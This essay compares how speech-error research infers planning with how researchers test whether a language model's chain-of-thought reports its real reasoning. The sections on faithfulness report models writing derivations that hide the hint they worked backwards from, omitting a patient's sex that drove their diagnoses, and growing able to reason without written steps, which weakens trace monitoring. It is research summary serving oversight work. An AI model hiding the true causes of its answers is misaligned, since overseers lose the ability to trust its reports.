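# Slips of the tongue as evidence of planning, and what they suggest for testing whether a language model's stated reasoning is faithful

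## Slips of the tongue, reasoning traces and the question of faithfulness

A slip of the tongue, or speech error, is an unintended departure from what a speaker was about to say. For example, one speaker who meant "this seat has a spring in it" said "this spring has a seat in it". The sentence is still grammatical because the two nouns swapped places. "Spring" came out three words early, so the speaker must have had the word ready before it was due. Nobody can observe directly how people plan their speech, so psycholinguists, who study the mental processes behind language, have used errors like this one to draw conclusions about it.

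Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make errors too. Many of them write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. This is text that looks like someone working through the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace in which a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle. The model calculates the hypotenuse as 16 instead of 13. Later, without correcting the 16, it adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and gets the perimeter right. If the shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres, the model's answer is 30, but a reader who used the 16 would get 33.

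Slips of the tongue and errors in a reasoning trace both give an outsider a glimpse of a hidden process. The inference from slips to how speakers plan speech is well established. Errors in a trace might similarly help someone test its faithfulness, meaning how far the trace reflects the process that produced the answer. This is still largely a proposal by analogy, and it needs support from experiments on models themselves.

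### Kinds of slip

Psycholinguists sort slips by what moved and in which direction. In an anticipation, an element appears too early, as when someone who means "a reading list" says "a leading list", using the "l" of "list" one word early. In a perseveration, an earlier element reappears too late, as in "pulled a pantrum" for "pulled a tantrum". In an exchange, two elements swap places. These can be whole words, as with the seat and the spring, or single sounds, as in "par cark" for "car park".

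Some slips are hard to classify because the misplaced sound has more than one possible source. A person who tries to repeat "thirty-seven silver thistles" may say "thilver", and the "th" could be left over from "thirty" or taken early from "thistles". Other slips substitute a word of similar meaning that appears nowhere else in the sentence, as when a speaker says "couch" for "chair".

In accommodation, the forms around an error change to fit it. Someone who meant "an aunt's money" said "a money's aunt". The two nouns changed places, and "an" became "a", as English requires before an "m". The possessive ending stayed where it was, but its sound changed from the "s" sound in "aunt's" to the "z" sound in "money's". So the speaker still applied the rules of grammar and pronunciation correctly to the misplaced words. Word slips also tend to preserve form class, or grammatical category, so nouns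 usually replace nouns and verbs usually replace verbs.

A speech error corpus is a collection of slips of the tongue. The philologist Rudolf Meringer and the psychiatrist Carl Mayer published the first systematic one in 1895. In the 1970s, the linguist Victoria Fromkin and the psycholinguist Merrill Garrett made such collections a main source of evidence about how people produce sentences. Collecting slips is slow because, by one estimate, speakers make only about one per thousand words.

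Each entry in a corpus of slips needs both what the speaker said and what the speaker meant to say. "This spring has a seat in it" is a slip only because the speaker meant something else. Collectors usually learn the intended sentence from the context or from the speaker, who often stops to correct the slip. A reasoning trace has no obvious equivalent of the intended sentence. A collector can record the correct value, 13, beside the written 16, but the model was not necessarily about to write 13. Defining "about to write" for a model requires looking at how it produces text.

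### How a model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word, part of a word or a few digits. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

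where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the "temperature", is a setting that makes the choice more or less adventurous. The program running the model then usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again with the text one token longer. As T approaches zero the randomness disappears and the likeliest token always wins.

The random draw matters for anyone who collects errors. Suppose (the figures are invented) that after "the square root of 169 is" a model gives "13" a probability of 97% and "16" a probability of 1%. About one run in a hundred will then contain the 16, even though the model's computation favoured 13. In another case the computation goes wrong and gives "16" a probability of 80%. The two errors look the same on the page, but someone who can inspect the probabilities can tell them apart. The unlucky draw is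 more like a slip of the tongue, because in a fairly literal sense the model was about to write something else. The likeness is loose, though, because nobody thinks that people choose words by a weighted random draw, and slips have a structure that random draws alone would not explain.

A longer trace is also more likely to contain an unlucky draw. If each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong draw, about 63% of 1,000-token traces would contain at least one, since 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63. Real chances vary a great deal from token to token, and many tokens are close to certain.

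A language model turns input text into output scores through a stack of processing layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations don't appear in the text, so a reader of the trace can't see them. If the model has selected a later word or an answer but hasn't written it yet, the evidence must be in the activations.

When a language model computes the next token, it can use every earlier token that fits in its context window, along with activations it computed for those tokens. A speaker has to rely on memory for the words already spoken. This difference suggests a simple explanation of the triangle example. The lengths 5 and 12 are still in the problem when the model reaches the line about the perimeter, so it can compute 13 at that point without having held a hidden 13 all along. We cannot tell from the trace alone which of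 these happened.

Writing can also help a model reason, because the tokens stay available. The layers allow only a limited number of computation steps for each token, and a written intermediate result lets the next round start from where the last one ended. AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?*, an explainer for general readers, illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. A juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. When asked straight away for the number of blue golf balls, OpenAI's early model GPT-3 answered 8. When the words "Let's think step by step" were added to the prompt, it wrote that there were 8 golf balls and therefore 4 blue ones. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in 2024. Developers train reasoning models to write such traces, and the models use them to pass information from one round to the next.

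None of this means that the trace reports how the model reached its output. Training rewards a model for its output, and a written step that improves the output need not describe the process behind it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) similarly treats the trace as another representation that a network learns to help produce its output, with contents that depend on the pressures of training. The paper also found that further training could make traces more useful for predicting what a model will do. How much a trace reveals therefore depends partly on how developers trained the model, and a finding about one model may not apply to another.

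### Two questions inside one word

People who ask whether a trace is faithful often conflate two questions. One is whether the trace is load-bearing, meaning that a different trace would have led the model to a different answer. The other is whether the trace is faithful, meaning that it reports the computation behind the answer, including anything outside the trace that influenced the result. Being load-bearing is a weaker property than faithfulness, because words can affect an answer without giving the reasons for it.

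Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness more finely, into four conditions. Causal relevance applies to individual steps, and a step is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. Causal dependence requires the conclusion to depend on the stated reasoning and not on some unstated factor. Completeness requires the trace to disclose all the critical causes of the answer, though not every internal operation. Soundness requires the reasoning to meet the proper standards, such as those of logic. Relevance and dependence belong roughly to the question about constraint, and completeness to the question about reporting.

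Barez and colleagues call the four conditions, including soundness, jointly necessary, but they also grant that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. For an audit, this concession matters more than the list of conditions. If the model had written 16, added 16 and answered 33, its trace might have been an accurate report of bad arithmetic. A wrong step therefore doesn't by itself show that a trace is unfaithful, and what the model does after the step is more informative.

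The two questions can have different answers for the same trace. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) provides the clearest example, using four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. The models needed their traces to reach the answer on a difficult medical diagnosis task. The patient's sex strongly influenced their diagnoses, but they almost never mentioned it in the trace. A model may therefore need its trace to carry intermediate results and still leave out another cause of its answer. The experiment also largely answers an objection to earlier demonstrations of this kind of failure, which used problems that a model could solve without a trace. The objection was that the trace was an afterthought in those cases, and that the reasoning would show on problems hard enough to require writing it out.

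Conversely, a model could in principle settle on an answer internally and then write an accurate account of how it did so. Editing the account would not change the answer, which was already fixed, but the account would still be true. To establish such a case, an investigator would need independent knowledge of the internal computation, which is usually missing.

Researchers can sometimes catch an inaccurate trace by looking inside the model. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in several steps that ended at 4. An analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and had chosen an intermediate value, 0.8, to reach 4.

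The two questions therefore call for different experiments. An experimenter can test whether a trace constrains the answer by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. Testing whether the trace reports the causes of the answer involves changing something outside it, such as a hint or a patient's sex, confirming that the answer shifts, and then checking whether the model acknowledges the influence. In one set of hint experiments that Barez and colleagues cite, two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hint about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. Barez and colleagues also cite other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

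An audit has to state which of the two properties it tests, because a good result on one doesn't establish the other. If an auditor changes a figure in a trace and the answer changes with it, the auditor learns that the answer depended on the figure, but not whether it also depended on something the trace left out, such as a patient's sex.

### Hard problems without written working

Researchers already rely on traces to support their claims, and developers rely on them for oversight. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods. They estimated that 217 of the papers, including 14 of the 35 medical ones, had a central claim that depended on the trace reflecting the model's internal computation. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers now commonly have one language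 model review another's actions, its trace, or both, in order to block harmful actions before they take effect.

Taylor and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release. AISI's summary of the work, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), concludes that several of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening, including models' need to write things down. The researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without written working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The models AISI tested earlier reached about 6 minutes at most. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty,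 not of how long the models took.

Pretraining is part of the explanation. In this first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a written trace when their perplexity after this stage is lower. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Some changes to the network's design also improved reasoning without a trace. Since pretraining is designed to lower perplexity, this ability is likely to keep growing as models improve,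 even if no developer intends it.

If a problem is too hard for a model to solve in its activations alone, an auditor can infer that a model that solves it relied at least partly on its written steps. The range of such problems is shrinking, which weakens this argument. But a model that can do without written steps may still use the ones it writes, just as a person who can multiply in their head may still read the figures off the paper. If the model still answers correctly when the trace is withheld, that shows only that the trace was unnecessary. To learn whether the model relied on the trace, the auditor has to change its contents.

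## How slips show that speech is planned ahead

An auditor can edit a model's reasoning trace and run the model again, but psycholinguists can't set the thought that a speaker is about to express. Garrett, in *The Analysis of Sentence Production* (1975), gave this as one reason for studying slips of the tongue. A slip disrupts a sentence without an experimenter's help, and both the parts that moved and the parts that stayed in place are evidence of how the speaker was assembling it.

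### From an exchange to a plan

The speaker who swapped "seat" and "spring", and so said "this spring has a seat in it", had "spring" ready early. We could infer that from an anticipation too, but an exchange also shows that the speaker kept the displaced word, "seat", while saying "spring has a", and then put it where "spring" should have gone. So both nouns were available at once, and the sentence had a place for a second noun before the speaker reached it.

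Someone who chose each word only when its turn came would have no reason to produce this pattern. They might say "spring" early because it was on their mind, but it would take a second coincidence for "seat" to land in the gap that "spring" left. One example could be a fluke, but Garrett's collection has 280 clear exchanges of sounds, words or parts of words. Exchanges are probably rarer than the early collections suggest. Together with shifts of a single element, they make up only about 0.6% of the errors in the corpus that *Simon Fraser University Speech Error Database (SFUSED) Cantonese* describes, but the argument only requires that they occur.

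The argument shows that the speaker had planned the words at least as far as "spring", and the speaker may have planned further. It doesn't show that the speaker had already prepared the sounds of those words.

Psycholinguists learn more from a slip by asking what it left intact. Butterworth's *Speech errors* (1981) set out the rules for drawing inferences from slips, which Fromkin had mostly used without stating. If something moves on its own, the speaker must at some point handle it as a unit. If slips preserve a category, such as noun or verb, the speaker must be keeping track of that category when the slip happens. And if a form changes to fit its new surroundings, the process that changes it must come after the slip.

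### The units that move

Fromkin (1971), in *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances*, applied this reasoning to more than 600 errors that she, her colleagues and her friends had noted over about three years. Where possible she asked the speakers what they had been thinking of saying. Because she knew that she might hear the errors she hoped to hear, she was stricter about kinds of error that were missing from an earlier tape-recorded collection. She accepted these only if other listeners had also heard the error or the speaker had corrected it.

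Most of the errors Fromkin collected involved single sounds, as in "cuff of coffee" for "cup of coffee". Groups of consonants often split. When "fish grotto" became "frish gotto", the "r" moved and left the "g" behind, so the speaker was not treating "gr" as a single unit. The "ch" sound is phonetically a "t" followed by a "sh", but Fromkin found no slip that split it. When "pretty chilly" became "chitty pilly", the whole "ch" moved. Linguists had long argued over whether "ch" counts as one sound or two, and the slips suggest that English speakers produce it as one.

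Some errors seem to involve units smaller than a sound. One speaker said "Cedars of Lemadon" for "Cedars of Lebanon". The name "Lebanon" has no "m" or "d", so neither sound can have moved from elsewhere in the word. But "m" is roughly a "b" with air flowing through the nose, and "d" is roughly an "n" without it. The speaker appears to have moved the nasal quality from one consonant to the other without changing what the lips and tongue did. Fromkin counted 32 errors she could explain this way. They were rare compared with errors in larger units, and many other slips could involve either a whole sound or a single feature, since a changed sound always differs from the intended one in some feature.

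Larger units can also trade places, including syllables ("butterpillar and catterfly"), words ("a laboratory in our own computer") and occasionally whole phrases. Only some combinations occur. Consonants swap with consonants and vowels with vowels. A sound from the start of one syllable usually moves to the start of another, as in "the nipper is zarrow" for "the zipper is narrow". Word stems don't swap with endings. Fromkin concluded that even faulty speech follows rules, many of them the same ones linguists use to describe correct speech.

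### Words and sounds travel differently

Fromkin wanted to know which units exist, while Garrett was more interested in how far each kind of unit moves and what limits that movement. Garrett and his colleague S. R. Shattuck had collected about 3,400 errors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), most of them over three and a half years and nearly all from spontaneous speech. He was wary of asking which kinds of slip were most common, because listeners notice some errors more readily than others (he himself rarely heard vowel errors) and because he and his closest colleagues had made a large share of the slips. He thought it safer to study one kind of slip at a time and ask what affected it.

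The collection contained 137 exchanges of sounds, 119 of them between two different words, and 97 exchanges of whole words. It also contained 46 "stranding" exchanges, in which the main parts of two words swapped places and an ending stayed behind, as in "a back trucking out" for "a truck backing out". The following percentages come from Garrett's counts.

| | Sound exchanges between words | Whole-word exchanges | Stranding exchanges |
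|---|---|---|---|
| The two words belong to the same form class | 23 of 119 (19%) | 84 of 97 (87%) | 16 of 46 (35%) |
| The two words are in the same clause | 110 of 119 (92%) | 80 of 97 (82%) | 42 of 46 (91%) |
| Two or more words separate them | about 11 of 119 (9%) | 48 of 97 (49%) | 4 of 46 (9%) |

When whole words change places, they nearly always belong to the same form class, such as two nouns or two verbs. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* has an example from George Bush, who meant to say "take the guns out of the hands of people" and said "take the hands out of the guns of people". When sounds change places, the form class of the words they belong to hardly seems to matter.

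The distances in the whole-word and sound columns are not directly comparable, because only the sound column includes exchanges between neighbouring words, about 51 of them. When two neighbouring words come out in the wrong order, nobody can tell whether they swapped or one jumped over the other, so Garrett counted his 72 errors of this sort separately. If neighbours are left out of both columns for a fairer comparison, two or more words separate the exchanged elements in about 16% of sound exchanges and 49% of word exchanges. This gap is smaller than the one in the table, but still large.

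Distance might also explain the difference in form class. In English, neighbouring words, such as an adjective and its noun, often belong to different classes, so any process that swaps things close together will mix classes more often. Garrett answered this objection by holding distance fixed. When exactly one word came in between, the two words involved belonged to the same class in 37 of 49 word exchanges, against 15 of 56 sound exchanges. All 17 word exchanges between clauses also involved words of the same class.

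Garrett concluded from these contrasts that speakers plan a sentence on at least two levels. At what he called the functional level, the speaker selects words and gives them grammatical roles, such as subject or object. The eventual distance between words matters little at this level, so two nouns with similar roles can trade places across half a sentence. At the positional level, the speaker puts the words in order and supplies their sounds. Here, elements interfere mainly when they will be close together in the spoken sentence, whatever their roles. Bock and Levelt (1994), in *Language Production*, cite a later count by Garrett that supports this distinction. The two words came from the same phrase in only 19% of word exchanges, but the two sounds did so in 87% of sound exchanges.

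Garrett rightly admitted that the evidence up to this point was thin. Some of the comparisons rest on a few dozen slips, and he had to use statistics that he distrusted for this kind of data. Slips in which word stems trade places but their endings stay behind support the theory better.

### The frame that stays behind

One speaker meant "I'm not in the mood for reading" and said "I'm not in the read for mooding". The noun "mood" and the verb "read" changed places, but "-ing" stayed in its original position and was attached to "mood" instead. Someone else said "it just sounded to start" for "it just started to sound", where the past-tense ending also stayed in place. In 33 of the 46 stranding exchanges, the only parts left behind were endings like these, which mark grammatical features such as tense, number or possession.

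The reverse error, in which the endings swap, would be just as easy to pronounce. A speaker who meant "the boys shouting disturbed us" could say "the boying shouts disturbed us". Garrett found no such swap among his 3,400 errors, though a single grammatical ending sometimes moved to a neighbouring word, as in "he go backs to" for "he goes back to".

To explain this, Garrett proposed that speakers first build a sentence frame from grammatical words and endings, then insert the nouns, verbs and adjectives into its open slots. In a stranding exchange, two of these content words go into each other's slots, and the frame is unaffected. This also explains why stranding exchanges occur regardless of the words' form class. The slot determines whether "mood" serves as a noun or a verb, so a noun in a verb's slot receives a verb's ending.

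The proposal also explains why sound exchanges rarely involve grammatical words. Only 2 of the 137 sound exchanges did, compared with 20 of the 97 word exchanges. Half of those 20 swapped prepositions, as in "Every time I put one of these buttons off, another one comes on." If sounds trade places while the speaker is inserting content words into the frame, the grammatical words that are already part of the frame can't take part in the exchange.

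Slips in which a wrong word replaces the right one fit the functional level. A speaker who says "at low speeds it's too light", meaning "heavy", has replaced one adjective with another. Bock and Levelt report that 99.7% of the word substitutions in one large collection were the same part of speech as the intended word. By contrast, exchanges showed almost no sign that meaning mattered. "I left the briefcase in my cigar" swaps two nouns that have little else in common.

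### What accommodation says about order

The slips so far show what a speaker has available at the same moment. Accommodation also shows the order in which the speaker makes decisions. In "a money's aunt" for "an aunt's money", the article fits "money", so the speaker chose its form after the nouns swapped. If the speaker had chosen the form before the swap, we would hear "an money's aunt". The decision to use an indefinite article must have been independent of the swap, because the article stayed in place.

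The same thing happens when only sounds move. Fromkin recorded "an arrent curgument" for "a current argument". The first word lost its "c" and so began with a vowel, and the article changed from "a" to "an" to match. This change follows a rule specific to articles, since English speakers don't put an "n" between the same vowels in "America is". The speaker must therefore have applied the article rule after the sounds moved. From such cases Fromkin derived an order in which sounds take their places, correctly or not, then articles and endings take the forms that fit their neighbours, and general habits of pronunciation apply last.

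Garrett found about 20 errors in the MIT collection that clearly required an accommodation, and the speaker made it every time. He also noticed that stress keeps its place in the sentence when words move. Someone who meant "stop beating your head against a brick wall" said "stop beating your brick against a head wall", with the stress where it would have been in the intended sentence. He used this as evidence against a rival theory, which held that strongly stressed words are spoken too early because the commands to the speech muscles are more active for them. If that were the cause, a displaced word should keep its stress.

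The argument about the article also applies to language models, because a model has to write "a" or "an" before the noun.

Fromkin also held that slips practically never break the sound patterns of the language. She quotes a slip attributed to the Reverend William Spooner, "minx in spoonlight" for "sphinx in moonlight". A straight swap would have given "sfoonlight", but English words hardly ever begin with "sf", and the "f" became a "p". Garrett likewise found no slip in his collection that produced a word beginning with "sd" or "sg", although people pronounce such sequences easily enough when they run "it's done" together in casual speech.

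He suggested that either the system that prepares speech can't assemble such sequences, or some internal check catches them before they are spoken. His evidence didn't settle which, and he knew of at least one exception, a broadcaster's "sforks and sfoons". Listeners may also hear an illegal sequence as a legal one and write that down, and later researchers have questioned whether these slips are as rare as the early collections suggest. The claim about sound sequences rests on the absence of such slips from a collector's notes, so it depends on how accurately the collector heard them. The same doubt applies to accommodation, though a listener would probably notice "an money's aunt".

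### Information that leaks between levels

Garrett's levels lead to two predictions. If speakers order the sounds of a sentence without consulting their vocabulary, sound slips should produce real words only as often as expected by chance. If speakers choose words by meaning and grammar before considering their sounds, words that replace each other or change places should sound alike no more often than expected by chance. Dell and Reich (1981) tested both predictions on a collection of speech errors in *Stages in sentence production* and found that neither held. Misordered sounds tended to make real words, as in Fromkin's "flesh queer water" for "fresh clear water". Words that replaced each other or changed places tended to sound similar. A substituted word was often related to the intended one in both meaning and sound, as "stop" is to "start".

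Garrett had instead concluded from his own data that sound errors produced nonsense about as often as real words, and he saw no sign that exchanged words sounded alike. But he had judged similarity by ear and counted only obvious cases, so he could easily have missed a tendency. Dell and Reich kept the idea of stages but proposed that information leaks from one stage to another through the speaker's mental store of words, which holds meanings and sounds together. The leak makes a particular choice more or less likely but doesn't determine it.

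Butterworth raised a broader difficulty for the idea that the stages of planning are independent. Some slips look as if two stages failed at once, as when a substituted word sounds like the right one and also fits another thought the speaker had in mind. If each stage failed independently once in a thousand words (an invented figure), both should fail on the same word about once in a million. Butterworth found far too many such slips in old and new collections for that to be plausible, and suggested that several processes run in parallel with checks between them.

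Bock and Levelt nevertheless assumed strict stages, in which each level receives information only from the level directly above it. They conceded that this was neither the majority view nor obviously correct, but defended it because others could easily test it. The basic inference from exchanges barely depends on this assumption. A speaker who says "this spring has a seat in it" had "spring" ready ahead of time, whether or not the levels interact in other ways. But if they do, a single slip is weak evidence of the level at which it happened.

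### Checking the inference in fluent speech

Bock and Levelt also raise an objection to the whole method. Errors happen when something unusual is going on, so a property inferred from them may belong to the malfunction and not to ordinary speech. Perhaps people have two nouns ready at once only in the rare moments when they are about to confuse them. Bock and Levelt answer that the most persuasive arguments rely on what stays right when something else goes wrong. A malfunction might well put "read" into the wrong slot, but it is much harder to see why it would also create a well-formed slot with an "-ing" attached.

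Experiments on fluent speech can test the point more directly. Michel Lange and Laganaro (2014) review several in *Inter-subject variability modulates phonological advance planning in the production of adjective-noun phrases*. In a typical experiment, people name pictures aloud while the experimenter presents a distracting word. If a distractor related to the second word of the phrase changes how quickly people begin to speak, they must already have been working on that word. In an experiment by Antje Meyer, speakers produced phrases such as "the arrow and the bag". Distractors related in meaning to either noun slowed them down, but distractors similar in sound sped them up only when they resembled the first noun. The speakers had apparently chosen both nouns before they started, but had prepared the sounds of only the first. Garrett's exchanges had also suggested that speakers plan words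 further ahead than sounds.

Other experiments have had different results, and some suggest that speakers can prepare the sounds of a whole short sentence before they begin. Michel Lange and Laganaro suspected that part of the disagreement came from differences between people. They asked French speakers to name pictures with two-word phrases such as "grand chat" ("big cat"). A distractor that sounded like the first word helped everyone, but one that sounded like the second word helped only people who were slow to start speaking. This suggests that those who started quickly prepared one word at a time.

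There is probably no single answer to how far ahead people plan. It depends on whether they are planning words or sounds and on who is speaking, and a collection of slips from many speakers averages over these differences.

### Anticipations against perseverations

The balance between anticipations and perseverations gives a rough measure of whether a speaker's system leans towards what is coming or towards what has just been. Researchers call it the anticipatory proportion:

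AP = anticipations / (anticipations + perseverations)

*Speech Errors Across the Lifespan* (Vousden and Maylor, 2006) gives a value of 0.75 for people without a language disorder, based on a collection of spontaneous errors. One speaker with aphasia, a loss of language ability that usually follows brain damage, had a value of 0.32. His errors mostly repeated what he had already said.

In 1997 Gary Dell and his colleagues Burger and Svec proposed a simple model of this balance. To speak in the right order, they argued, a person has to activate the present sound, shut down the past one and get the next one ready. In the model, a plan is connected to all three sounds with a strength w, which grows with practice. The present sound receives activation w, and the future sound receives a fraction b of that, or bw. The past sound receives nothing new but keeps some activation, r, from when it was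 current.

The tendency to anticipate depends on the future sound's activation relative to the present one's, which is bw/w, or just b. The tendency to perseverate depends on r/w. If errors occur in proportion to these tendencies (a simplification that leaves out timing), then

AP = b / (b + r/w)

With invented values of b = 0.2 and r = 0.1, a poorly learned phrase with w = 0.25 has an anticipation tendency of 0.2 and a perseveration tendency of 0.4, so the anticipatory proportion is one third. Practice that raises w to 1 leaves the anticipation tendency at 0.2 but cuts the perseveration tendency to 0.1. This halves their total and raises the anticipatory proportion to two thirds. The model therefore predicts that whatever makes people more accurate will also make a larger share of their remaining errors anticipatory.

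Dell and his colleagues had found that the anticipatory proportion rose when people practised tongue twisters and when they said them more slowly. Vousden and Maylor looked for the same pattern across ages by having children and adults repeat phrases such as "chef's sooty shoe soles" in time with a metronome. Eight-year-olds made 18.9 errors per 100 words, eleven-year-olds about 8 and young adults 4.4. The adults had a higher anticipatory proportion than either group of children, but the two groups of children did not differ significantly from each other. In a second experiment, young adults made more errors at the faster of two speeds, and their anticipatory proportion was lower. People aged 65 to 84 did not differ from young adults in error rate or anticipatory proportion, which is compatible with the theory. Across nine combinations of group and speed, a tenfold rise in the error rate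 went with a fall of about 0.25 in the anticipatory proportion.

This proportion compares the influence of upcoming words with that of words already spoken. It doesn't measure how many words ahead someone has planned, so a speaker who plans two words ahead could have the same proportion as one who plans ten. It also depends on when speakers stop themselves. One of Fromkin's speakers, meaning to say "Kathy can type", said "Tathy" and then started again. This may have been an anticipation, or the first half of an exchange that would have ended in "kype". Garrett found that interrupted slips of this kind were much more common than completed exchanges, so a speaker who stops quickly may seem more anticipatory than one who carries on.

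The people in these experiments had also just memorised the phrase, so they still made anticipations even when they didn't have to decide what to say.

### The message and its wording

Garrett begins his paper by separating two things people do when they talk. They form a message, by which he means an intention to communicate something, from what they perceive, remember and want. They also turn that message into a sentence and the sentence into movements of the mouth. He studied only the second, and both of his levels, functional and positional, describe how a message becomes speech. Fromkin's model likewise begins with "a 'meaning' to be conveyed" and does not explain where the meaning came from.

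An audit of reasoning is mostly about the part that Garrett set aside. Suppose a student means to say "the hypotenuse is thirteen" and says "the thirteen is hypotenuse". The slip is good evidence that the student had both words ready before starting to speak, but it gives no evidence of whether the student calculated the length, remembered it from another triangle or copied it from a classmate. The same words would have been ready in each case, and the same slip could have followed.

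Some slips can be traced back to the message. A speaker who hesitates between "lecture" and "lesson" may say "lection". The two words in such a blend are usually only rough synonyms, but either would have suited the situation. Garrett took this as a sign that the message isn't made of words, since a speaker whose message already contained "lecture" would have had no reason to hesitate. These slips are evidence about the form thoughts take before people put them into words, but not about how people arrive at those thoughts.

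Butterworth retells a more dramatic case from Meringer and Mayer's 1895 collection. A man was describing events that he privately considered *Schweinereien*, or disgusting behaviour. He was trying to put it mildly and meant to say that certain facts had come *zum Vorschein*, to light, but he said "Vorschwein" instead. The slip exposed a judgement that he was leaving out of his account, and an auditor would like a model's errors to expose such omissions too.

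But Meringer and Mayer knew what the slip meant because they asked the man, and he confirmed he had been thinking of the word. Without such confirmation, an interpretation is much less secure. Sigmund Freud described a woman who said her family all had *Geiz* (greed) when she meant *Geist* (cleverness), and he traced the slip to a buried reproach against her father. He may have been right, but the two words also sound alike, and people often confuse similar-sounding words without any buried reproach.

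Message and wording are harder to separate in a reasoning model than in a human speaker, because the model can use its written steps to work out the answer. An odd word in a trace might be a fault of expression or a fault in the reasoning itself. Meringer and Mayer could settle the matter by asking the speaker, but an auditor cannot settle it by asking the model, because the accuracy of the model's account of its own reasoning is in doubt.

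## Collecting and classifying errors, in speech and in reasoning traces

Fromkin and Garrett collected most of their slips from conversations around them. Frisch and Wright note in *The phonetics of phonological speech errors* (2002) that the people who wrote down errors for such early collections were usually taking part in the conversation. They had to notice an error and remember its exact form while keeping up their side of the conversation. These collections therefore reflect what listeners notice as well as what speakers do, a problem that had already worried Garrett.

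### Notebooks and recordings

One alternative is to search transcripts of recorded conversations. Garnham, Shillcock and colleagues, in *Slips of the tongue in the London-Lund corpus of spontaneous conversation*, read transcripts of British conversations totaling at least 170,000 words and listed 191 slips, or at most about one per 900 words. They considered this a low estimate because they left out doubtful cases. One speaker, for example, said "for a k- second". The "k" might have come early from the middle of "second", or the speaker might have started to say "a couple of seconds" and then changed course. The researchers couldn't ask the speaker and didn't have the audio. Only 2 of their 191 slips (about 1%) were exchanges, compared with about 8% in Garrett's collection.

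The Simon Fraser University Speech Error Database (SFUSED) is based mostly on audio recordings. The linguist John Alderete describes its English part, which has over 10,000 errors, in *Simon Fraser University Speech Error Database* (Alderete, 2025). Collectors noted the first 1,112 errors in live conversation, then switched to podcasts and found another 8,949 in about 360 hours of recordings. Each collector trained for about a month and could replay or slow down the recordings.

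A second person checks what the collectors submit. In the Cantonese part of the project, collectors submitted 3,678 possible errors and checkers accepted 2,502, according to *Simon Fraser University Speech Error Database (SFUSED) Cantonese*. They typically rejected false starts, changes of plan and habits of a particular speaker.

Even with recordings, the English collectors caught only about one error in three. They found one every 2.43 minutes, but Alderete gives an estimate that speakers make at least one every 48.5 seconds. At 150 words a minute, that would be about one slip per 120 words, far more than the one per thousand that people have often assumed.

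Collectors can miss errors without distorting the evidence, as long as they miss all kinds at about the same rate. Alderete and Davies (2018), in *Investigating Perceptual Biases, Data Reliability, and Data Discovery in a Methodology*, tested this with eight collectors. Different listeners found different errors in the same recordings, but the error patterns had similar frequencies across listeners. The difference was larger between errors collected from recordings and errors noted on the spot, and those noted on the spot were more prone to bias in what people hear.

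### Exchanges are rarer than they seemed

In *Speech errors and phonological patterns* (Alderete, Chan and colleagues, 2019), exchanges made up 47 of 839 errors noted on the spot (5.6%), but only 2 of 533 errors from recordings (0.38%). An exchange such as "heft lemisphere" for "left hemisphere" spoils two words, so it is probably easier to hear than an error that spoils only one, such as "left lemisphere".

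Other collections differ even more. In *Cross-Linguistic Trends in Speech Errors*, Alderete (2022) surveys earlier work and notes that exchanges are under 1% of errors in some studies and over a third in others. In the 2019 figures, exchanges are 54% of the errors in the data that Dell and Reich used. These percentages depend too much on the collector to show a speaker's habits.

However, the basic argument for planning requires only that exchanges occur. They still make up 0.57% of the English errors from recordings, or about 50 cases that listeners could replay.

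The evidence on form class also holds up fairly well. Alderete and Davies confirmed in the English database that wrong words tend to be the same part of speech as the intended ones. The tendency was somewhat stronger in errors noted on the spot, but the difference was not significant. Garrett's comparisons of how far words and sounds move are less secure because they rely on slips that he and his colleagues happened to notice, although studying one kind of slip at a time reduces this problem somewhat.

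### Slips that break the sound rules

Fromkin and Garrett also thought that slips almost never produce sound sequences that the language forbids. Recordings have weakened this claim. In the SFUSED recordings, a speaker talking about a dream said "mreans" for "means", although no English word begins with "mr". Alderete and Tupper (2018), in *Phonological regularity, perceptual biases, and the role of phonotactics*, examined 2,228 errors within words and found that most obeyed the rules for combining sounds, but more broke them than earlier work had suggested.

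In an earlier collection, the psycholinguist Joseph Stemberger had found violations in about 1% of sound errors. In the English database, Alderete and colleagues found them in about 5.5% of the errors from recordings and 1.6% of those noted on the spot. Listeners apparently miss many illegal sequences or hear them as legal ones, as Garrett's critics had suspected.

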